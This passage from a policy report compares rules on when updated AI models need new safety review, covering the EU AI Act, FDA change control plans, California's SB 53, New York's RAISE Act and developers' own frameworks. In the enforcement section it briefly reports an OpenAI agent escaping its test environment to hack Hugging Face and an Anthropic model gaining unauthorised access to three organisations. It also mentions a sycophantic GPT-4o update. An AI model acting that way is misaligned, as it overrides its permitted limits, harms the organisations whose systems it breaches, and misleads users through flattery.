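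These deadlines would suit many of the failures of 2025 and 2026, but the trigger might not have applied to them. The Code focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. A sycophantic chatbot might fall under manipulation, but OpenAI could have argued that flattery did not undermine its case on any of these risks. The cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time made the model less capable, so it would almost certainly not have required a new report.

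A developer can skip the six-monthly update, and need not bring in independent outside evaluators for a given risk, if the new version is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment itself. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new version to cause harm, find at most negligibly higher scores on suitable quick tests of dangerous capabilities, and know of no other change likely to increase the risk.

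An earlier draft had a comparable route for "safely derived models". *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* recommended applying the idea to updates, so that a developer would not have to start again after a change that neither raised capabilities nor weakened safeguards. This seems a reasonable way to use limited testing effort. Its weak point is that a small test comparing the model before and after an update may well miss a real difference.

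Under the Code, regulators learn much more than users do. Developers publish a summary of a Model Report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a business that relies on a model may never learn that an update led to a new report. Meta refused to sign the Code, and developers that don't sign have to show compliance in other ways. Even developers that sign are not legally presumed to comply, because only harmonised standards create that presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

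### Enforcement in late 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

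The best-known requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. One possible argument against coverage is that the Act exempts testing before release.

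In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents had occurred and how they had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission came close to asking whether the companies should have revised their Model Reports. But its publicly known requests are about security incidents, and it does not appear to have accused a developer in any of them of failing to reassess an ordinary update.

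Formal enforcement may take a while. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short. Campaigners, including the Future Society, want it to impose fines and remove models from the market if necessary. They also want it to be able to verify the computing power and test results that developers report, since the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. Verification would also help with updates, because the developer is the first to decide whether a change is material.

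Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission is also preparing procedural rules that would let any of six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year limit on imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years. A case could therefore concern a model version that was retired long ago, and neither side could easily prove its claims without a record of what the developer changed and when.

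### Consulting platform workers

Unlike the AI Act's update rules, which lead to assessments and reports, the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives workers a say. It applies only to companies that organise work through a digital platform, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Article 13 requires these companies to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems, or to lead to "substantial changes" in their use. These systems track workers, allocate jobs, set pay or suspend accounts. Where workers have no representatives, the company must inform them directly.

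The directive does not define "substantial changes", but it requires notice for smaller changes too. Under Article 9, a platform must give workers written information before it makes changes that affect working conditions, the organisation of work or the monitoring of performance. If a delivery app starts giving more weight to how often couriers accept orders, that affects how it organises work, so couriers should get notice. If the new weighting shifts most of the evening orders to a small group, the change looks substantial, and the couriers' representatives should have a chance to discuss it before it takes effect. A new model that allocated orders exactly as before would require neither notice nor discussion.

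Software that allocates work according to workers' behaviour is also on the AI Act's high-risk list, so from December 2027 one update could fall under both laws. A provider that planned the update in its conformity assessment would not need a new assessment. Planning the update would not exempt the platform from consultation, because couriers have the same interest in a large change to their work whether or not it was planned.

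Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The first disputes will probably be about the word "substantial", which American and Canadian unions have argued over for decades.

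## Changes agreed in advance for medical devices in the United States

Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a future change to a medical device, and the tests for that change, at the same time as the device itself. The manufacturer can later make the change without a new review. The AI Act will allow similar advance planning for high-risk systems. The first US plans date from 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

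The FDA's ordinary rule for device changes fits machine learning badly. Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices from 1995 to 2023 and found that 97% took this route. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to the intended use.

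A change can require a new submission whether it improves or worsens the device. Companies usually retrain a model to make it more effective, so more useful retraining is more likely to require a new submission. European manufacturers face a similar rule, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, and many freeze their models in response, even though the models' accuracy then declines over time.

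### The FDA's test for software changes

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply the rule. A company that intends a change to significantly affect safety or effectiveness will probably need a new submission. For any other change, it works through four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, the company probably doesn't need a submission.
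2. Does it only bring the software back to the specification of the last cleared version? If so, the company probably doesn't need a submission.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the company probably needs a submission.
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use? If so, the company probably needs a submission.

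A change that passes all four questions can usually go ahead, although completely rewriting a core algorithm may require a submission even if the company claims that performance is unchanged.

In the FDA's hypothetical examples, whether a manufacturer must submit a change depends largely on how the change works. One manufacturer makes a laboratory analyser 20% faster by shortening the chemical reaction, and must submit the change because it could alter patients' results. Another makes its analyser 5% faster by moving samples into position more quickly, and doesn't need a submission. A company that enhances an algorithm for detecting life-threatening heart rhythms must submit the change because it affects which rhythms the device detects.

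The word "could" makes this test stricter than one based on measured results. If a company's risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the company must submit the change even if every routine test goes well. If the assessment finds no such risk but testing produces unexpected results, the company must reconsider. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to assess what a new reward signal could do to GPT-4o and could not have relied on good test scores alone.

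A company can make many small changes to a device without a submission, but it must compare each new version with the most recently cleared one and make a submission once the combined effect of the changes is large enough.

### Changes recorded in the company's own file

When a company decides a change doesn't need a submission, it writes down its reasoning and keeps it on file. The FDA requires a record of every design change, whether the company calls it a patch, a hot fix or a tweak. Inspectors can demand these records. The company's next 510(k) should also describe any earlier changes that affect the kind of information given in the original submission.

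This leaves the first decision to the company, which has an interest in avoiding the cost and delay of a submission. The file still constrains the company, which has to commit to an explanation before it knows whether the change will cause trouble. A similar duty would suit AI providers, since it costs little and doesn't delay urgent fixes.

But a private file gives users no notice and prevents outsiders from checking how well the system works. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of devices authorised in 2024, relied on the FDA's public summaries and could not assess later algorithm updates or drift in performance. It is therefore unknown how often companies keep a change on file when they should have submitted it, or fail to record one at all.

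### The three parts of a plan

The FDA proposed these plans for AI devices in 2019. In December 2022, Congress gave them a statutory basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer does not need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency reissued this guidance on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), and the reissued version is the current one. A plan has three parts:

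- The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes. It gives their expected frequency and specifies whether software or people will make them, and whether every device will change in the same way or each hospital's device will adapt separately.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
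- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes affect one another, and describes their combined effect.

The protocol should provide for comparing an updated model with the original device, to catch a gradual decline. It should also provide for comparing it with the last modified version, because a model that has improved over several updates could suddenly get worse and still perform as well as the original.

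Changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable, and the new model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, a company makes a planned change to ventilator software but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

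The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan is. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

### What users are told

Manufacturers must give users adequate directions for using a device, and the FDA can require extra labelling for a device that will change under a plan. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell users that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance, and explain how users will hear about changes, for instance through a version history.

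If a device must carry a unique identifier, a new version needs a new identifier. Under a similar rule for AI models, Google could hardly have redirected a dated Gemini name to a newer model.

The public summary of the device should include the planned changes, the test methods and the performance requirements, but the manufacturer can leave out trade secrets. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider letting users read the new labelling before they install an update, or decline the update.

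It suggests rerunning earlier patients' data on the new model and telling users and patients if the results differ in a clinically important way. This would partly answer Hatherley's objection that update cards don't deal with individual patients, though it wouldn't explain why a result had changed.

### A retrained image classifier

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The FDA uses a similar device as an example, but the numbers here are illustrative. The cleared version works with scanners from two makers, and the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to work with a third maker's scanners too.

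The manufacturer collects new images from several hospitals and sets some aside for testing. No patient appears in both the training and test data, and the developers cannot see the test images. Sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes that the model flags, and specificity is the share of correctly placed tubes that it does not flag. The plan requires the manufacturer to show that each is at least 85%, allowing for chance, and that sensitivity does not fall by more than five percentage points for any listed group of patients.

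The retrained model flags 360 of the 400 misplaced tubes in images from the new scanners, or 90%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives:

90% ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400) = 90% ± 2.9 percentage points

The lower end is 87.1%, so the model passes. With only 100 misplaced tubes and the same 90% result, the lower end would be 84.1% and the model would fail. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to run a large test.

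| Check | Requirement | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, new scanners | Lower end of interval at least 85% | 360 of 400 (87.1% to 92.9%) | Pass |
| Sensitivity, existing scanners | Lower end of interval at least 85% | 364 of 400 (88.2% to 93.8%) | Pass |
| Specificity, all scanners | Lower end of interval at least 85% | 1,760 of 2,000 (86.6% to 89.4%) | Pass |
| Sensitivity, patients over 80, existing scanners | At most five points below the cleared version | 78 of 100, down from 90 of 100 | Fail |

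The model passes every overall check but misses 12 more of the 100 misplaced tubes in patients over 80. Under the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. Hospitals keep the cleared version, which still doesn't support the new scanners. The FDA allows a second test if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan, perhaps a batch of corrupted image files.

The manufacturer could also retrain the model and try again, but repeated attempts weaken the test. A model whose true sensitivity was exactly 85% would have about a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity check once, but about a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. If the same test images are reused, developers also gradually learn which changes improve results on those images. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. A good plan would limit the number of attempts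 or require new test images for each one.

Collecting the images could be the most expensive part. If one X-ray in 50 shows a misplaced tube, the manufacturer needs about 40,000 X-rays to find the 800 misplaced tubes needed for this test. The subgroup rule will also block some harmless updates, because a group of 100 can easily lose a few points by chance. That seems acceptable here because hospitals can keep using a version that works.

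The plan should also cover what happens after a successful release. The manufacturer might check a sample of the radiologists' findings each month and restore the previous version if sensitivity fell below 85%.

### Evidence on plans in use

The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by 5 December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Establishing how many have plans is much harder. According to the study of devices authorised in 2024, its count of plans may be too low because the public summaries aren't standardised. A low count could therefore mean that few companies have plans or that few summaries mention them.

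Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has been updated under its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity. The developers used a locked test set with no patients from the training data and checked that performance in subgroups was no more than a set margin below the previous version's. This procedure is close to the one in the illustrative example, so the method is evidently workable for at least one real device.

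Public summaries often omit the information needed to judge such an update. Among the 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size, and the median among those that did was 300. Only 4.5% reported the demographics of the people studied. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a plan's subgroup checks cover the right groups or include enough patients. But all of these devices predate the FDA's guidance on plans, so newer summaries may be better.

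It is also unknown whether plans make updates safer. No study appears to have linked recalls to changes made under a plan, and a comparison would be difficult while the number of plans is uncertain. Evidence that a plan protects sensitivity would not show that patients do better. Only three of the devices in the 1,357-device study had been tested on patient outcomes, according to its title.

### Why general-purpose models fit only in part

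A plan depends on agreement about what a device is for and how to measure whether it still works. Radiologists can usually agree on whether a feeding tube is in the right place. But a chatbot may help with a tax return, a computer program and a bereavement, and much of this work has no agreed correct answer.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to MedTech Dive, such devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, so the agency is considering benchmarks as part of its review. The sycophantic GPT-4o update could still have passed under a plan based on benchmarks, because none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

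Free text is also hard to grade. Developers often use a second language model as a judge, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The judge may also change between tests, so a rise in score from 82% to 88% could mean that the medical model improved or that the judge became more lenient.

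A device maker that builds on another company's model may not control that model's updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the underlying model can affect refusals, formatting and version control, while the device maker has limited access to information about the model. The device maker must still evaluate the finished product. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to updates by the model's developer, for example through contracts or technical controls.

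The FDA has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models. This would help its reviewers but would not by itself oblige developers to announce updates. A device maker with a plan would do better to use a fixed snapshot of the model, test the next one before switching, and negotiate enough notice of the old snapshot's retirement to finish testing its replacement.

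The agency has not decided how to regulate changes to these devices. According to Covington, it has suggested that the evidence required for managing changes could depend on a device's risk, but it has not specified how much scrutiny each risk level would bring, and formal policy could take months or years. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper has drawn more than 500 comments.

Providers of general-purpose models could still use plans for narrow changes. A provider that wanted to serve the same weights on faster hardware could agree on a set of prompts, measure how much the answers normally vary, and promise not to release the change if answers on the new hardware varied more than that. For a filter with a defined job, such as blocking requests for malware, the plan could set limits on both missed malware requests and wrongly blocked requests. New post-training is much harder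 to plan for because it can affect almost any answer. A company that uses the model for one well-defined task could write a plan for that task, but passing the plan's tests would provide little evidence about the model's other uses.

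## California's "substantially modified" test and developers' own re-evaluation rules

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. SB 53 doesn't define that phrase. Each large developer must instead explain how it decides in a document that no regulator has to approve. American device makers also write their own plans for future changes, but the FDA must authorise a plan before a company can rely on it.

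### Who must publish a report and what it contains

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to update it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the update brings the model under the law even if its name stays the same. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model is covered only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself, which hardly any company would.

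A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, count as large frontier developers and must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can meet these requirements with a system card that contains the same information.

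SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helps with weapons, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A report on an updated model can therefore omit that the model has become more flattering or less accurate. The report also doesn't have to name the snapshot that the developer tested, so SB 53 doesn't resolve the mismatch that auditors found between safety reports and the models customers call.

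Customers get no advance warning either, because the developer can publish the report on the day of release. Developers don't have to publish a transparency report when their own staff use a model, but large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

### Who decides what "substantially modified" means

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover how the developer determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't have to write a framework, so they don't have to publish their test for substantial modification.

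Leaving the test to developers has some advantages, since they know their systems best and a definition written in 2025 could have become outdated. A large developer must also follow its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But SB 53 sets no minimum for the test. A developer could decide that only a new round of pre-training counts as a substantial modification, and it would comply as long as it followed that rule. If it later made a material change to the framework, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

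No California agency clearly has the power to define "substantially modified." Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but that duty does not cover "substantially modified." An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. No binding interpretation appears to exist yet, and the first will probably come from a court.

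A court could reasonably start from the purpose of the report that SB 53 requires, and treat a model as substantially modified when its last report is no longer accurate on something the law requires it to cover. The table applies that reading to some real and hypothetical updates by a large developer, as if the law had covered all of them.

| Change | Would the last report become inaccurate? |
|---|---|
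| GPT-4o becomes more flattering, April 2025 | Probably not, because flattery is outside catastrophic risk |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking gets less time to reason, January 2026 | Probably not, because the model becomes less capable |
| A model gains the ability to produce audio | Yes, even if the risk is unchanged |
| New post-training greatly improves a model's hacking skills | Yes |
| The developer weakens a filter on weapons questions but keeps the same weights | Yes, if the report relied on the filter |

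The filter is the hardest case because a developer could argue that it had modified the product around the model, not the model itself. SB 53's broad definition of an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" supports the opposite argument. But the law identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which suggests that legislators were thinking mainly of the weights.

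### New York's law and the federal framework

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will introduce almost the same trigger on 1 January 2027. As in California, large developers' frameworks will have to explain when a model is modified enough to require disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act closely tracks California's law in many respects.

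Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. If a software company rewrote the system prompt of a medical assistant built on Claude, it would not have to file a report, however much the assistant's answers changed. Anthropic would not have to file one either, because it would not have made any change.

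New York does have a regulator that could define the phrase. The Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says this authority covers rules needed to implement the Act, which seems broad enough to include a definition. The office could, for example, list changes that always count, such as a new type of output or the removal of a safeguard that the last report relied on. Developers usually release the same model in both states, so they might in practice follow New York's definition in California too.

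A June 2026 executive order called for a separate, voluntary federal framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is unclear whether an update to a released model counts as a release. If every update did, a 30-day review could delay minor fixes. An exemption for small changes therefore seems likely, but it would require a definition of "small".

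### Anthropic's move from numbers to judgement

Before any law required it, developers had rules on when to test a changed model. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, in 2023. It called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or three months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar work.

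Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power and methods 1.5 times as efficient, the increase is:

2 × 1.5 = 3

Two successive threefold increases are each below the fourfold threshold, but together they make a ninefold increase. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) compared each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, so the model after the second increase would have needed one. This version also let the company's Responsible Scaling Officer order an assessment at any time. It measured fine-tuning by elapsed time because Anthropic had no better way to estimate how much fine-tuning had improved a model.

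In October 2024, Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. In its policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. This supports the company's explanation, since a hurried test can easily underestimate a model. But Anthropic had just missed its deadline, so it also had an obvious interest in a longer one, and the change allowed twice as much fine-tuning to accumulate before the next assessment.

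Anthropic then used a simpler, fixed baseline for sabotage risk. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But "clearly" was open to interpretation, and Anthropic admitted that deciding whether Opus 4.6 had crossed a related threshold was more subjective than it would have liked.

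Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy and dropped both the fourfold and the six-month tests. Its main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem, in which a developer that paused to add safeguards could be overtaken by less careful rivals. That argument concerns what to do with a dangerous model and doesn't explain why Anthropic should stop counting months between tests. The company's other reasons come closer to explaining it. Anthropic considers fixed lists of safeguards too rigid and thinks AI is developing too fast to specify the right evaluations far in advance. In a personal essay on the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise them.

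Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that certain risks significantly exceed those it has analysed before.

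Anthropic compares each release with models it has already analysed, so small improvements add up. But the company decides what "significantly" means, and an update that makes a model less honest without making it more capable would not meet the test.

The regular Risk Reports should eventually cover such an update, though perhaps slowly. Each report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. An update released the day after that date could be left out and wait another six months for the next report, a total delay of about seven months. Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards in line with what a Risk Report describes, or to disclose noteworthy deviations, generally in later reports. A weakened filter could therefore be disclosed even if the weights had not changed. About once a year, an outside reviewer will check whether Anthropic followed the policy's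 main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's triggers

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in 2023, called for tests after any twofold increase in effective compute. The April 2025 version replaced that threshold with a list of cases: new frontier models, changes in deployment that make earlier reports out of date (such as letting customers fine-tune a model), and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. The last case is somewhat circular, because a developer may need to test an update to discover that the gain is unexpectedly large.

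In May 2026 OpenAI added a compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and summarises how the company follows the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI promises to update a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples include capabilities that "materially change through further post-training", new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents. OpenAI also checks every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report.

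OpenAI limits these triggers to models subject to the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires a framework to cover how the developer decides when a model has been "substantially modified", but the phrase doesn't appear in OpenAI's document. It would be better for OpenAI to adopt the triggers explicitly for California, even though it could argue that they already serve the same purpose because it sells much the same models in both places. California officials currently have no stated test to hold the company to.

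The document provides for "light touch" evaluations to decide whether a fuller assessment is necessary, for example when OpenAI releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. This is a sensible answer to the circularity in the Preparedness Framework, since a simple test can show whether a more thorough one is worthwhile. However, OpenAI says only that it "may" run these tests "from time to time", so skipping one would not break the rule.

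A flattering update like GPT-4o's would probably not count as harmful manipulation, by which OpenAI mainly means influence operations and election interference. OpenAI prefers to deal with these by monitoring models after release. The Preparedness Framework concerns harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas the newer document starts at the California thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

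In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI added that it requires one review before a research model moves to staff use and another before public release. A change in who can use the model triggers these reviews, even if the weights stay the same. This makes sense because a model can do more harm once thousands of people have access to it. Updating a model that is already public doesn't change who can use it, so the update would not trigger either review unless OpenAI treats the updated version as a new research model.

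Google DeepMind has also abandoned a numerical rule. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Under the September 2025 version, Google assesses a frontier model before its first external deployment and repeats the assessment for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

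| Rule | Trigger | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | "4x or more in Effective Compute", six months of fine-tuning, or the officer's discretion | Compute, elapsed time, judgement |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | Capability, by the company's judgement |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Elapsed time |
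| OpenAI, May 2026 | Capabilities "materially change" | Capability, by the company's judgement |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | New uses or integrations "materially increase risk" | Change of deployment |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Check "once every six months" | Elapsed time |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Move from research to staff use, or to release | Change of deployment |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold effective compute or three months of fine-tuning | Compute, elapsed time |
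| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Capability, by the company's judgement |

All three companies have replaced thresholds set as multiples of compute with words such as "significantly" and "materially". There is a good case for this, because post-training and new tools can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. Outsiders couldn't check the old thresholds either, since they could never see a model's effective compute. They can check only triggers based on the calendar. For example, they can count the months between two Risk Reports, but only Anthropic knows whether it assessed an update and decided it wasn't significant.

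A fixed review schedule requires work even when nothing has changed, and it can leave a dangerous model update unreviewed for months. It works best as a backstop for a test based on capability or behaviour. OpenAI's six-month check is a weaker backstop than Anthropic's regular report, because OpenAI can decide that no update is needed without publishing anything.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

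On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in its API without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get one. On 15 April, OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to continue publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release".

OpenAI had a plausible reason for the distinction. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, argued that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed. On that view, the public would learn little from a full report on a weaker model about the worst harm OpenAI's models could do.

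Critics thought this overlooked how much GPT-4.1 had improved on the model many developers were using. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o across the board. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told TechCrunch that the gains made a safety report more important. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called system cards the AI industry's main tool for transparency.

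The two sides were using different baselines. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its most capable model, while a developer moving from GPT-4o needed a comparison with GPT-4o. OpenAI's baseline makes sense for catastrophic risks, but only if the weaker model's safeguards are at least as good as the stronger one's. It is a poor baseline for everyday behaviour, where a less intelligent model can easily be worse. Soon after the release, outside researchers reported that GPT-4.1 was more prone to misaligned answers or misuse than GPT-4o in some tests.

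OpenAI's use of "frontier" was also hard to predict. Its examples of past frontier releases included o3-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and deep research, a tool for writing long reports. OpenAI did publish some test results for GPT-4.1 in May, on a new web page for safety evaluations, so the disagreement was partly about timing and detail.

SB 53 would settle a similar dispute differently, because it classifies a model by the computing power used to train it, not by whether its developer has a better one. If OpenAI had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train GPT-4.1, it would have had to publish a transparency report. But OpenAI has not disclosed the figure, so outsiders could not have told whether the law applied. California's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify when its recommended definitions apply, and this case shows why that matters.

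### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model without publishing a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Tulsee Doshi, a product leader for Gemini, told TechCrunch that experimental releases were a limited way to get feedback and that Google would publish a card when the model became generally available. Doshi added that Google had already tested the model for safety.

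Google made the model available to all users of the Gemini app within days, so the release was hardly limited. It published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release and about two months before general availability. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complained that the card contained very little information and had come weeks after the public got access. Google published a fuller version later that month.

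The critics also cited commitments Google made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where it and other developers agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and to be open about how they did so. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that agreement in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments.

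Google's defence is stronger on testing than on disclosure. If it tested the model before release, as Doshi said, it may well have kept its promise to assess risks. But people who used the model in those three weeks had no report to consult, and they faced the same risks whether or not Google called it experimental. A brief provisional model card on the first day would have answered most of the criticism without delaying the release.

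Google could try a similar argument under SB 53, which does not count making a model available to outsiders as deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. A small trial with selected testers would clearly qualify for this exception. An app offered to the general public probably would not, even if the developer learned from the feedback, because people mainly use it to get answers. A California court might have to draw much the same line as the French courts that considered workplace pilot programs, and it would again be useful to know how many people use a tool and for how long.

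### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The best-known dispute under SB 53 so far concerns whether OpenAI kept its own safety commitments. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with advanced hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

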